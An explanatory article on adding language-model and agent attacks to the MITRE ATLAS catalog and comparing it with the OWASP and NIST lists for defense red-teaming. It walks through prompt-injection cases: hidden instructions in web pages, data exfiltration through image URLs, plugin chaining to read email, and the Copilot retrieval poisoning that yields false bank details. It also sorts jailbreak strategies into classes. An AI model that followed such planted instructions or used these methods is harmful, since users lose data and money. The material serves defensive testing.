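# Adding language models and agents to the attack catalogs used in defense red-teaming

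## What attack catalogs are and how language models changed what they must describe

An attack catalog is a public, numbered list of the methods people use to break into, deceive or misuse a kind of computer system. Security teams use these lists for red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, with permission, as an adversary would. The main catalog for artificial intelligence is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS and modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

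MITRE and its partners wrote the first version of the ATLAS attack catalog for the machine learning systems companies used around 2020, such as malware detectors, face recognition and machine translation. Language models can also be attacked with ordinary sentences, and MITRE has been adding these attacks to ATLAS since 2023. Over the same years, the US Defense Department went from studying generative AI in a task force to giving it to its workforce, so its testers now need entries for systems the early catalog did not cover.

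### The parts of an ATLAS entry

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has four kinds of linked records. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of achieving it. A mitigation is a countermeasure. A case study describes one attack step by step, with a technique and a tactic for each step. The entry on evasion shows how these records are linked.

| Part | Content in the entry on evasion |
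|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0015 |
| Technique | Evade AI Model: giving a model crafted data, or a deepfake, that it fails to identify correctly |
| Tactics | Initial Access (AML.TA0004), Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007), Impact (AML.TA0011) |
| Mitigations | Among others: several different models in place of one (AML.M0006), varied sensors (AML.M0009), deepfake detection (AML.M0034) |
| Case studies | Among others: a malware traffic detector (AML.CS0000), a face recognition service (AML.CS0004), translation services (AML.CS0005) |

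AML stands for adversarial machine learning, and the letters after the first dot show the type of record: T for a technique, TA for a tactic, M for a mitigation, and CS for a case study. A further suffix marks a sub-technique, so AML.T0000.001 (searching preprint repositories) falls under AML.T0000 (searching technical publications in general). The numbers change less than the names. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists AML.T0015 as "Evade ML Model", and MITRE now uses "AI" instead of "ML" in that name but has kept the number.

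MITRE lists evasion under several tactics because people deceive models for different reasons. Two people in China bought face photographs on a black market, turned them into video with blinking eyes, and fed the video through a virtual camera to the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. MITRE files that step under Initial Access because deceiving the model got them into the tax system. They then collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In another case, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley made public translation services drop sentences and swap words. MITRE files that step under Impact because the bad translation was itself the harm.

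In the malware case, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a published design for a detector of malicious web traffic. They obtained a dataset of about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers and used it to train a stand-in for their employer's detector. The stand-in caught about 99 percent of the malicious traffic. The researchers then removed header fields that malware does not normally need, queried the stand-in and adjusted the samples until it rated the malicious packets benign with more than 80 percent confidence. Each step in this chain has its own technique number, and AML.T0015 covers only the last.

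MITRE marks every case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the three above, only the tax fraud was an incident. Researchers staged the other two, which shows that the attacks work but not that criminals use them. Each technique also has a maturity label and tags for the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary enterprise software. AML.T0015 is tagged only for predictive AI.

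### From the 2020 threat matrix to ATLAS

The catalog began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with partners including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. To show why it was needed, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) cited a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The partners modeled the matrix on ATT&CK's layout so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework, and they started it with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems.

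A primer for analysts, MITRE's *Adversarial Machine Learning 101* (2020), sorted the attacks by what the attacker does to the model:

- In evasion, the attacker alters an input until the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
- In model theft, which the primer calls functional extraction, the attacker queries a model until it is possible to build an equivalent copy.
- In poisoning, the attacker contaminates the training data, for instance to plant a trigger that later produces a chosen output.
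- In inversion, the attacker recovers features of the data that trained the model.

Attackers often use these attacks together. Microsoft found that model theft was usually a step toward evasion. In the translation case, for example, the Berkeley group first built a copy of the services' models, then used it to find inputs that also made the originals fail.

ATLAS took its present name in June 2021, when MITRE (2021) launched its website with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK. The two MITRE added, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in for it. Both fit the situation the primer had treated as typical, in which an attacker can only send queries to a model through an interface and read the answers.

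### What a language model application is made of

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the text it can take in at once. Apart from what the model learned in training, anything that influences an answer has to be in that window, and developers fill it from several sources.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that tells the model how to handle what users type. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the application adds the user's input to the system prompt and gives the model both as a single command. Many applications also add documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model answers from them. A military assistant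 that answers questions about regulations would typically work this way, because regulations change more often than models are retrained.

A tool is a function, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or runs code, that a language model calls by producing text in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context window. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, receiving the result of each call before producing the next, until it reaches its goal or hits a limit.

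Each addition to a language model system lets text from more people reach the model. A chatbot with only a system prompt takes in text from its developer and its user. An agent that reads email and browses the web also takes in text from anyone who can send it a message or publish a page.

### Instructions and data in one stream

All of this text reaches the model as one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the application's computation as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. In the paper's example, p is an instruction for an agent to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it, and d is the report. Whoever files the report writes d and can put instructions in it. Text that makes a model follow such instructions is a prompt injection.

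For an agent, the string grows with each tool call. After two calls it is p ‖ d ‖ a₁ ‖ o₁ ‖ a₂ ‖ o₂, where each a is a call the model produced and each o is its result. A hostile sentence in o₁ is therefore still in the context when the model chooses its third action, unless the software has removed it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers now largely know how to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never treats the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent protection. The NCSC says that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions, since "there is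 only ever 'next token'", and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Developers do mark off the parts of a prompt with delimiters, role labels and warnings, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the internal vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word has a different representation in a document than in an instruction. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) goes further and gives the system prompt, the user's input and the model's response separate streams. It compared single-stream and multi-stream versions of two small models, with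 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The multi-stream versions had a lower attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, on nearly every benchmark, without any training against attacks. These results suggest that a model's design can help, but the designs only make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas a parameterized query rules out SQL injection. A tester therefore still has good reason to assume that a model may act on any text in its context.

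Altering an image to fool a classifier is a different kind of attack from prompt injection. A classifier assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, and the attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that changes the label. The search usually takes many queries, or a stand-in model to practice on. The altered pixels carry no instruction, and the worst direct result is a wrong label, although whatever relies on that label may then do harm. A prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, written by someone who may have no account on the system and may never query it. The result can be any text the model is able to write or any call its tools will accept.

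A catalog for language models therefore has to describe how text reaches the system and what that system can do, as well as the model's weakness. For example, the test that MITRE now recommends for prompt injection (AML.T0051) covers instructions that arrive through user input, retrieved data, documents, messages, websites, images, metadata and tool output.

### Planning a test from the catalog

In July 2026 MITRE added red-teaming to ATLAS as a separate mitigation, AML.M0035, with a procedure for planning, running and reporting a test. The team first diagrams the system's components, its data flows and the points where a human makes a decision. It also agrees on rules of engagement, covering which accounts and techniques are allowed, when to stop and how to handle evidence. Next it describes the adversary's aims, access and skill. It selects techniques that fit from the catalog only after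 these steps, and ranks them by likelihood and potential damage.

A team testing a hypothetical assistant that searches maintenance manuals and can send email would leave out AML.T0015, because the assistant classifies nothing. It would include RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), which MITRE suggests testing by planting controlled misleading content in the sources the system indexes. For leaks of sensitive data (AML.T0057), the team plants synthetic secrets and tries to extract them through prompts, retrieval and tools. For tool calls (AML.T0053), it tries to make the assistant choose an unauthorized tool, pass unsafe arguments or exceed the user's privileges. The team defines what will count as success before starting. Afterward, it removes the planted material, reports both failed and successful attacks, and tests again after the developers make fixes.

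Realistic scenarios usually need ATT&CK as well. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives the example of a conventional theft of an access key, which lets an AI agent call privileged tools. Some of the work can be automated. In early 2023 the ATLAS team released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac. According to MITRE, they add ATLAS techniques to CALDERA, its existing tool for imitating attackers.

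When a test team reports an attack under its catalog number, developers, buyers and other test teams can all look up the same description. But terms used elsewhere don't always correspond to a single catalog entry. *Securing AI Systems* matches its "model extraction" to one ATLAS entry, AML.T0024.002, but its "model poisoning" to several, including one on the supply chain and one on backdoors. Results reported under the same number also may not be comparable, because two teams can both report success with AML.T0070 after using different documents, questions and numbers of attempts. A team that tests only what the catalog lists will miss attacks that nobody has yet submitted, so MITRE's procedure also calls for human testers who develop attacks specific to the system.

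### Authorization in the Defense Department

Before a system can run on a network of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order), an authorizing official must accept its security risk and grant it an authority to operate. Test results inform that decision. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI. Cloud systems also have an impact level, which grades the sensitivity of the information they handle. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* lists four: level 2 for public or noncritical information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified information and national security systems, and level 6 for classified information up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates commercial clouds against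 these levels. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* reports that DISA has granted Google a provisional authorization at level 5.

An impact level covers data and how it is hosted. A language model in a level 5 cloud still receives its instructions and documents as one stream, so officials need the model tested in its application to learn whether it will follow an instruction planted in a document. The security controls these officials review are separate from ATLAS techniques, but according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), MITRE's SAFE-AI report links the two by mapping ATLAS threats to the controls in SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of safeguards for information systems.

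## The 2023 updates: prompt injection and jailbreaks enter the catalogs

MITRE gave prompt injection and jailbreaks their own numbers in ATLAS on October 25, 2023. Five days later it added three case studies about language models, and on November 6 it announced the update, which it had made with Microsoft (MITRE, 2023). Livesay (2023) reported that ATLAS then held more than 50 tactics and techniques.

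### The new entries

Five of the entries from that day concern attacks on language models themselves. MITRE has since renamed two of them.

| Number | Current name | Earlier name | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | Same | Gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions, either directly (.000) or through content the model reads (.001) | Realized |
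| AML.T0053 | AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM Plugin Compromise | Uses access to a model to call the tools connected to it | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0054 | LLM Jailbreak | Same | Gets a model to produce what its training or guardrails should withhold | Realized |
| AML.T0056 | Extract LLM System Prompt | LLM Meta Prompt Extraction | Obtains the developer's instructions to the model | Feasible |
| AML.T0057 | LLM Data Leakage | Same | Gets a model to reveal private data from its training, its connected sources or other users | Demonstrated |

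The lowest maturity label is Feasible, for attacks researchers have shown can work. Next is Demonstrated, for attacks testers have carried out on realistic systems, and the highest is Realized, for attacks criminals or other adversaries have used. MITRE labels direct injection Realized but indirect injection only Demonstrated. A team that ranks techniques by these labels would test direct injection first, even for an assistant that is mainly exposed through the documents it reads. The labels depend on what people have reported to MITRE, so they are a poor guide to what an adversary could do next.

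MITRE also added two tactics that day, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, and a technique for finding insecurely stored passwords and keys (AML.T0055). All three come from ordinary network security. ATLAS needed them because an attacker who controls a model with tools can then attack the software around it.

The announcement named three case studies behind the update: a leak through ChatGPT plugins, a math application called MathGPT, and PoisonGPT, a language model altered to give a false answer. The announcement called them incidents, but ATLAS now labels all three as exercises.

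PoisonGPT differs from the other cases because none of the seven steps in MITRE's case study uses any of the five entries above. Researchers at Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model, so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent, so a buyer running that test would not have noticed the edit. The researchers then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public library of models, under a name one letter short of the original's. An attack like this needs no hostile prompt, since the attacker changes the model before anyone deploys it.

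### Direct injection and the MathGPT case

To separate direct from indirect injection, the formula F(p ‖ d) needs one more part. The model computes F(p ‖ u ‖ r), where p is still the developer's prompt, u is the user's message and r is any retrieved material. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and writes u to make the model follow it where it conflicts with p.

MathGPT shows why this can matter even when the user is alone with the application. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic but could write programs that did it correctly, so MathGPT had GPT-3 turn each math question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the result. In January 2023, a user named Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tried several ways of overriding the developer's prompt and found that GPT-3 would write code unrelated to math, which the application also ran. One program displayed the host computer's settings,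 including the secret key MathGPT used to pay for GPT-3, and another made the application stop responding.

With the key, an attacker could have run up charges on the owner's account. The developers replaced the key, which dealt with the theft, and began filtering certain prompts, but the filter doesn't change the underlying design, in which software runs whatever code the model writes. MITRE published this case on March 1, 2023, almost eight months before it assigned a number to prompt injection. The current version of the case study maps the attack to direct injection, tool invocation and unsecured credentials, among other techniques.

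### Indirect injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes part of r, and the user who writes u is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Earlier work by Perez and colleagues had shown that users could redirect applications built on GPT-3 or make them reveal their prompts. Greshake and colleagues considered attackers other than the user, and argued that having a model process text retrieved from outside is comparable to running a stranger's code.

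They described several ways of delivering the text:

- Passive delivery relies on retrieval. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and waits for a model to fetch them. Search engine optimization can make this more likely.
- In active delivery, the attacker sends the instructions to the target, for example in an email that an assistant will process.
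- User-driven delivery tricks people into entering the instructions themselves, for example by pasting text they copied from the attacker's website.
- Hidden delivery makes the instructions hard to notice. A short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or the attacker can encode the text or place it in an image.

Greshake and colleagues then found a version of nearly every harm known from ordinary computer security: theft of data, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated information and denial of service. An email assistant that can read and send messages could spread an injection as a worm, with each infected message carrying the instructions to the next assistant. They also noted that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out how to persuade the user or what to search for. The attack takes less skill and money than planting a backdoor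 in a model during training, and it requires almost no knowledge of the model.

The evidence for this was a set of demonstrations on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that the researchers built with GPT-4. These qualitative examples showed that the attacks could work on deployed products, but not how often they would. MITRE made one of the demonstrations a case study in the October 2023 update (AML.CS0020). Bing Chat could read pages open in the user's browser if the user allowed it. Kai Greshake prepared a page with instructions in a font of size zero, so that a person could not see them. Once the page was open, Bing Chat followed the instructions even if the user did not ask about the page. It began to talk like a pirate, coaxed the user into giving personal details such as a name, and offered a link whose URL contained those details.

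User-driven delivery does not fit neatly into the direct or the indirect form. Willison (2023), in *14th April 2023*, described a version by the researcher Roman Samoilenko in which a website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the attacker's words arrived as part of u. ATLAS defines direct injection as coming from an adversary acting as the user and indirect injection as coming through a separate data channel, and this attack involves neither. A test team that checks only retrieved documents for hostile instructions will therefore miss those in pasted text.

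### The ChatGPT plugin leak

In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins, tools from other companies that could, for example, read web pages or search for flights. The researcher behind the security blog Embrace The Red found that a web page could use a plugin to take a copy of a user's conversation. *ChatGPT Plugins*, the researcher's account, explains that the attack depended on how ChatGPT displayed images. A model can only write text, so it shows a picture by writing a reference with the picture's web address, and the user's browser fetches the picture from there. Anything in the address goes to the server that receives the request, so the attack only needed the model to put the conversation into the address.

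MITRE's case study (AML.CS0021) records seven steps:

1. The researcher wrote a prompt that would make ChatGPT include an image whose address contained the conversation (AML.T0065, LLM Prompt Crafting).
2. The researcher placed the prompt on a web page (AML.T0079, Stage Capabilities).
3. A user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites (AML.T0078, Drive-by Compromise).
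4. ChatGPT followed the prompt and wrote the image reference, with the chat history in the address (AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection).
5. ChatGPT's interface loaded the image without a click from the user, which sent the history to the attacker's server (AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering).
6. In a further demonstration, a page read through WebPilot made ChatGPT call the Expedia plugin and search for flights that the user had not requested (AML.T0053, now AI Agent Tool Invocation).
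7. The user lost privacy and became easier to target again (AML.T0048.003, User Harm).

MITRE created four of these seven technique numbers, those in steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, in March and April 2025. The 2023 catalog therefore had a number for the injection but none specifically for the image that carried the data out. MITRE does not use the general entry on data leakage (AML.T0057) in this case study, although it might seem to cover the theft. A team that searched ATLAS for leaks by that number alone would miss the best-known example.

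#### A slow and partial repair

Samoilenko had noticed the image problem in late March 2023. The Embrace The Red researcher found it independently a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on April 9. OpenAI eventually replied that displaying images in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

Microsoft responded differently to a similar leak in Bing Chat. By June 15, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, it had introduced a policy that let the browser load images only from a few trusted domains. Such a policy fails if an attacker can receive data on one of those domains. In November 2023 the same researcher got conversations out of Google's chatbot, Bard, by hosting the receiving program on a domain that Google owned and therefore trusted. Google has since fixed that leak as well.

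OpenAI acted in December 2023 (Willison, 2023, *21st December 2023*). ChatGPT's web page began sending each image address to an OpenAI service, which checked whether the image was safe to display. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports a quick test of the check with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine still loaded, so an attacker could leak a little text one character at a time, though slowly and conspicuously. The iPhone app lacked the check because OpenAI had built it into the web page and would have to add it to each app separately.

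Each of these repairs blocked one way for data to leave one product, but the model could still follow instructions on a web page. A tester who confirms such a fix needs to try every version of the product. Other ways to get data out have since been found. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT from the GPT-5 period, including new indirect injections that could take private information from a user's chat history and stored memories.

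#### From a leak to the user's email

The flight search in step 6 did not harm the user, but it showed that text from one plugin could trigger another. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* repeats the attack with Zapier, a plugin that could read a user's email. A web page contained instructions for ChatGPT to fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarize it, and send the summary to the attacker by having WebPilot open a URL that included it. The attack used no images, so a safety check on images would not have prevented it.

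Computer security has long called this problem the confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the user had given ChatGPT access to email that the web page could not access itself. Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions through an authenticated step outside the chat. Embrace The Red points out that a confirmation link inside the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it.

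### How a jailbreak differs

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and some attacks are both. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who the attacker is, whose rule the attack breaks and who is harmed.

| | Who attacks | Whose rule it breaks | Who is typically harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application developer's | The application's owner, as with MathGPT's key |
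| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who can write what the model reads | The developer's and the user's | The user, as in the plugin leak |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The limits that the model's maker or operator put on its output | Often people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a scam the model helps to write |

The flight search is a prompt injection without a jailbreak. ChatGPT had no reason to refuse to search for flights, and the request was wrong only because it came from a web page instead of the user. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against attacks like this one, because the request looks harmless. A person who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing has jailbroken it without prompt injection, since there are no application instructions to override and no planted text.

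Attackers can also combine prompt injection with jailbreaking. MITRE notes that an adversary may jailbreak a model to extract data or call tools. A planted document can contain a jailbreak along with its other instructions, in which case the attacker is a third party and the user may never see the text that removed the model's limits.

The difference also affects the choice of countermeasures. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes three that MITRE and its partners added to the catalog after the 2023 update. Alignment means training a model to follow safety and content policies. Guardrails limit and monitor the model's output. Guidelines are controls between the user's input and the model that steer its response. All three apply most directly to jailbreaks, where the problem is the content of a request or an answer. For the plugin leak, the remedies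 in *ChatGPT Plugins* are changes to the application. They keep plugins from seeing the whole conversation, stop one plugin from calling another, and handle images through a separate feature.

ATLAS's entries on direct injection and jailbreaks overlap, so two testers could reasonably file the same successful prompt under different numbers. The direct injection entry includes prompts meant to produce harmful content, which is the usual aim of a jailbreak. The jailbreak entry includes attempts to override earlier instructions, which is the usual method of an injection.

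### The classes of jailbreak in the current entry

The jailbreak entry has changed since 2023. An older wording, preserved in insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, describes a jailbreak as placing the model in a state in which it responds without any restrictions. The current wording requires only that the attacker elicit output the model is meant to withhold. This makes more sense for testing, because a model can give one forbidden answer and refuse the next, and a tester might not count that as a success under the older wording.

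MITRE now describes three broad ways of producing a jailbreak. The most familiar is a prompt that a person writes by hand, and the entry lists nine common strategies, which fall into a few groups:

- Some claim authority over the model's rules. The prompt tries to replace earlier instructions, or presents compliance as necessary for the main task.
- Others change the setting of the request. The model is to play a character without restrictions, or to put the forbidden content in a story, a hypothetical case or a lesson.
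- Several disguise the request. The attacker asks for an analysis, a template or an example that happens to contain the content, demands a rigid output format, or uses translation, encoding or euphemisms.
- The attacker can also work on the model's momentum. A conversation may begin harmlessly and cross the line in small steps, or a prompt may end with words of agreement that make a refusal less likely.

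The second way is to have software search for prompts. Some programs automate the strategies above, for example by rewriting a prompt until it works. Others optimize a string of tokens directly, which produces text that looks like nonsense but still changes the model's behavior. Some of these methods need the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Others only send queries and read the answers, so they also work against commercial models whose weights are private.

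The third way is to change the model. An attacker with the weights can retrain it to refuse less, edit it, attach an adapter (a small set of additional weights) or remove the guardrails around it. MITRE cites a paper on using such adapters to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters. People share models altered in these ways on Hugging Face, so a user may not need to alter one themselves.

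The attacker's access determines which of these classes belong in a test. An ordinary user of a model that runs on a company's servers can try prompts and automated searches but cannot access the weights. If an organization runs an open model on its own computers, an insider or intruder might also replace or edit it, so the team should check who can write to the model's files. Jailbreak prompts go out of date quickly because model providers strengthen their guardrails as new ones appear, so a test that uses only last year's prompts will make a model look safer than it is. Colter and colleagues mention an example that Verizon contributed, a person using the name Pliny the Prompter who repeatedly posts jailbreaks of the latest models and keeps a public collection of them.

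### The OWASP and NIST lists

Two other organizations publish lists that test teams use alongside ATLAS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit known for its ranking of the ten most serious risks in web applications. It published a *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* in August 2023, shortly before the ATLAS update, and a revised list for 2025. In December 2025 it added a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, for systems that act through tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy of attacks and defenses. The current edition is from March 2025.

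An ATLAS entry is a method an attacker uses at some step of an attack. An OWASP entry is a risk in an application, which can be an attack or a design fault. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and defines terms for them. The table shows the closest match in each list for prompt injection, jailbreaks, retrieval poisoning (planting false or malicious text where a model will retrieve it) and tool misuse (making an agent use a permitted tool for a purpose its owner did not intend).

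| Attack | ATLAS | OWASP 2023 | OWASP 2025 | OWASP agentic list | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051 | LLM01, Prompt Injection | LLM01, Prompt Injection | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Direct prompting attacks; indirect prompt injection |
| Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Within LLM01, as another name for direct injection | Within LLM01, as a form of prompt injection | No separate entry | A direct prompting attack |
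| Retrieval poisoning | AML.T0070 | No separate entry; planted instructions fall under LLM01 | LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; LLM01 for planted instructions | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | AML.T0053 | LLM07, Insecure Plugin Design; LLM08, Excessive Agency | LLM06, Excessive Agency | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | No separate class; a possible result of prompt injection |

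#### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

In its 2023 list, OWASP treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. It narrowed the term in the 2025 list. According to a summary on the site of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, OWASP now treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection in which the model "disregards its safety protocols entirely."

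NIST classifies these attacks differently from ATLAS. Its broad category, the direct prompting attack, covers any attack by the main user through the model's input. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on output. A direct prompt injection is one in which the user's text competes with instructions from someone more trusted, such as the developer. One prompt can be both, but neither category contains the other. ATLAS gives jailbreaks and prompt injections separate numbers, and its definition of a jailbreak, unlike NIST's, includes changing the model's weights.

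These differences can change the result of a test. Suppose a contract requires a team to test an assistant for prompt injection, and the team follows the OWASP list. It makes 180 jailbreak attempts, and 2 succeed. It also plants instructions in 20 documents, and 10 succeed. The team can truthfully report an attack success rate of 12 in 200, or 6 percent. But planted instructions succeeded 50 percent of the time, and the owner of an assistant that reads outside documents needs to know that rate. A less careful team could run only the jailbreaks and still say it had tested for OWASP's first risk.

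Separate numbers reduce this problem but create another. A team that thinks of jailbreaks as something users do might test AML.T0051, leave out AML.T0054, and never check whether a planted document can remove the model's limits. A test plan is safer if it states, for each attack, where the text enters, which rule the attack should break, and what counts as success. The team can then add the catalog numbers, and readers who use another list can still tell what the team tested.

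#### Disagreements about documents, tools and system prompts

ATLAS lists retrieval poisoning as a separate technique, while NIST groups it with indirect prompt injection. But a poisoned document may contain no instructions, only a false statement that the model then repeats. A team that checks only whether the model obeyed injected instructions would record that attack as a failure, even though the user received the false answer.

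ATLAS describes tool misuse as something an attacker does. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers the developer's earlier mistake of giving the system more functions, permissions or freedom than its task requires. A tester can find that mistake by reading the system's configuration alone, but still has to try the attack, because a tool that the assistant needs can also be misused. OWASP's agentic list includes tool misuse by attackers as a separate risk, ASI02, and CIRCL notes that the list ranks agent goal hijacking first.

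The lists also differ on how much a stolen system prompt matters. MITRE treats the prompt as intellectual property that an adversary may want to steal. OWASP's 2025 list includes system prompt leakage (LLM07), but OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. A tester following ATLAS would report any extraction of the prompt as a successful attack. Under OWASP's reasoning, the serious finding would be a password in the prompt, or an access rule that the application enforces nowhere else.

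## The Microsoft 365 Copilot test and the entries on retrieval poisoning

In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give its user false bank details for another company. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that uses the user's email and files to answer questions. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, presented the attack on August 8 at Black Hat, a security conference. In March 2025, MITRE made the attack a case study (AML.CS0026) and added entries on retrieval that it and Zenity had developed from it.

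In the attack, an employee who has to pay a supplier asks Copilot for the supplier's account number. Copilot searches the employee's mail, finds the attacker's message and gives the account number from that message, while citing a file the employee has reason to trust. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, notes that the attacker did not need to break into an email account first, unlike in several other attacks in Bargury's talk.

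### The attack as ATLAS records it

MITRE divides the exercise into 14 steps.

| Step | Entry | Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | Reconnaissance | Zenity learned that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even if nobody opens it |
| 2 | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | AI Model Access | Zenity used Copilot to develop the attack and carry it out |
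| 3 | Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) | Discovery | Probing revealed the markers that separate the parts of Copilot's prompt |
| 4 | System Instruction Keywords (AML.T0069.001) | Discovery | Probing also revealed Copilot's internal names for its search function and for emails |
| 5 | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Resource Development | Zenity wrote text that a question about bank details would retrieve |
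| 6 | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Resource Development | Zenity developed the instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot |
| 7 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access | Zenity emailed the text to a user at the target organization |
| 8 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Defense Evasion | Zenity hid the malicious part of the email from the recipient |
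| 9 | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Persistence | The email stayed in the index, ready for any matching search |
| 10 | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | Defense Evasion | Part of the email looked to the model like an excerpt from a real document |
| 11 | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Execution | Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it |
| 12 | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Privilege Escalation | Copilot used only that email and disregarded its other search results |
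| 13 | Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Defense Evasion | The instructions controlled the reference shown with the answer |
| 14 | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Impact | A user who trusted the answer would have paid the attacker |

On March 12, 2025, MITRE created the nine numbers in steps 1, 3 to 6, 8 to 10, and 13. With the 2023 entries, a tester could have correctly reported that an indirect prompt injection misused a search tool, but the report would not have explained why Copilot picked this email out of a full inbox or why the user would believe the answer.

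### What the new entries let a tester report

AML.T0064 lets a tester report exposure as a separate finding. Copilot's index included unopened mail from strangers, so the usual advice not to open suspicious messages would not have protected the user. A team can report this even if all its later steps fail, and the system's owner can respond by excluding outside mail from the index.

AML.T0066 covers writing the text and AML.T0070 covers getting it into the index, a distinction that helps a team explain why an attack failed. If the planted text never entered the index, the controls on who can add documents worked. If it entered but no question retrieved it, the text may have been badly written, and a better version could succeed. MITRE files RAG Poisoning under Persistence because the email takes effect each time a search retrieves it. A tester should therefore repeat the question in new conversations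 and on later days, and also from other users' accounts if the poisoned source is a shared document rather than one person's inbox.

AML.T0071 covers a narrower case, in which the attacker writes part of a document to look like a separate search result and the model treats it as one. MITRE notes that this gets past data monitoring tools, and that nobody can delete the false document directly because it exists only inside another one. An administrator tracing a false answer would have to find the email that contained the false document. A test of this entry should include the cleanup as well as the attack.

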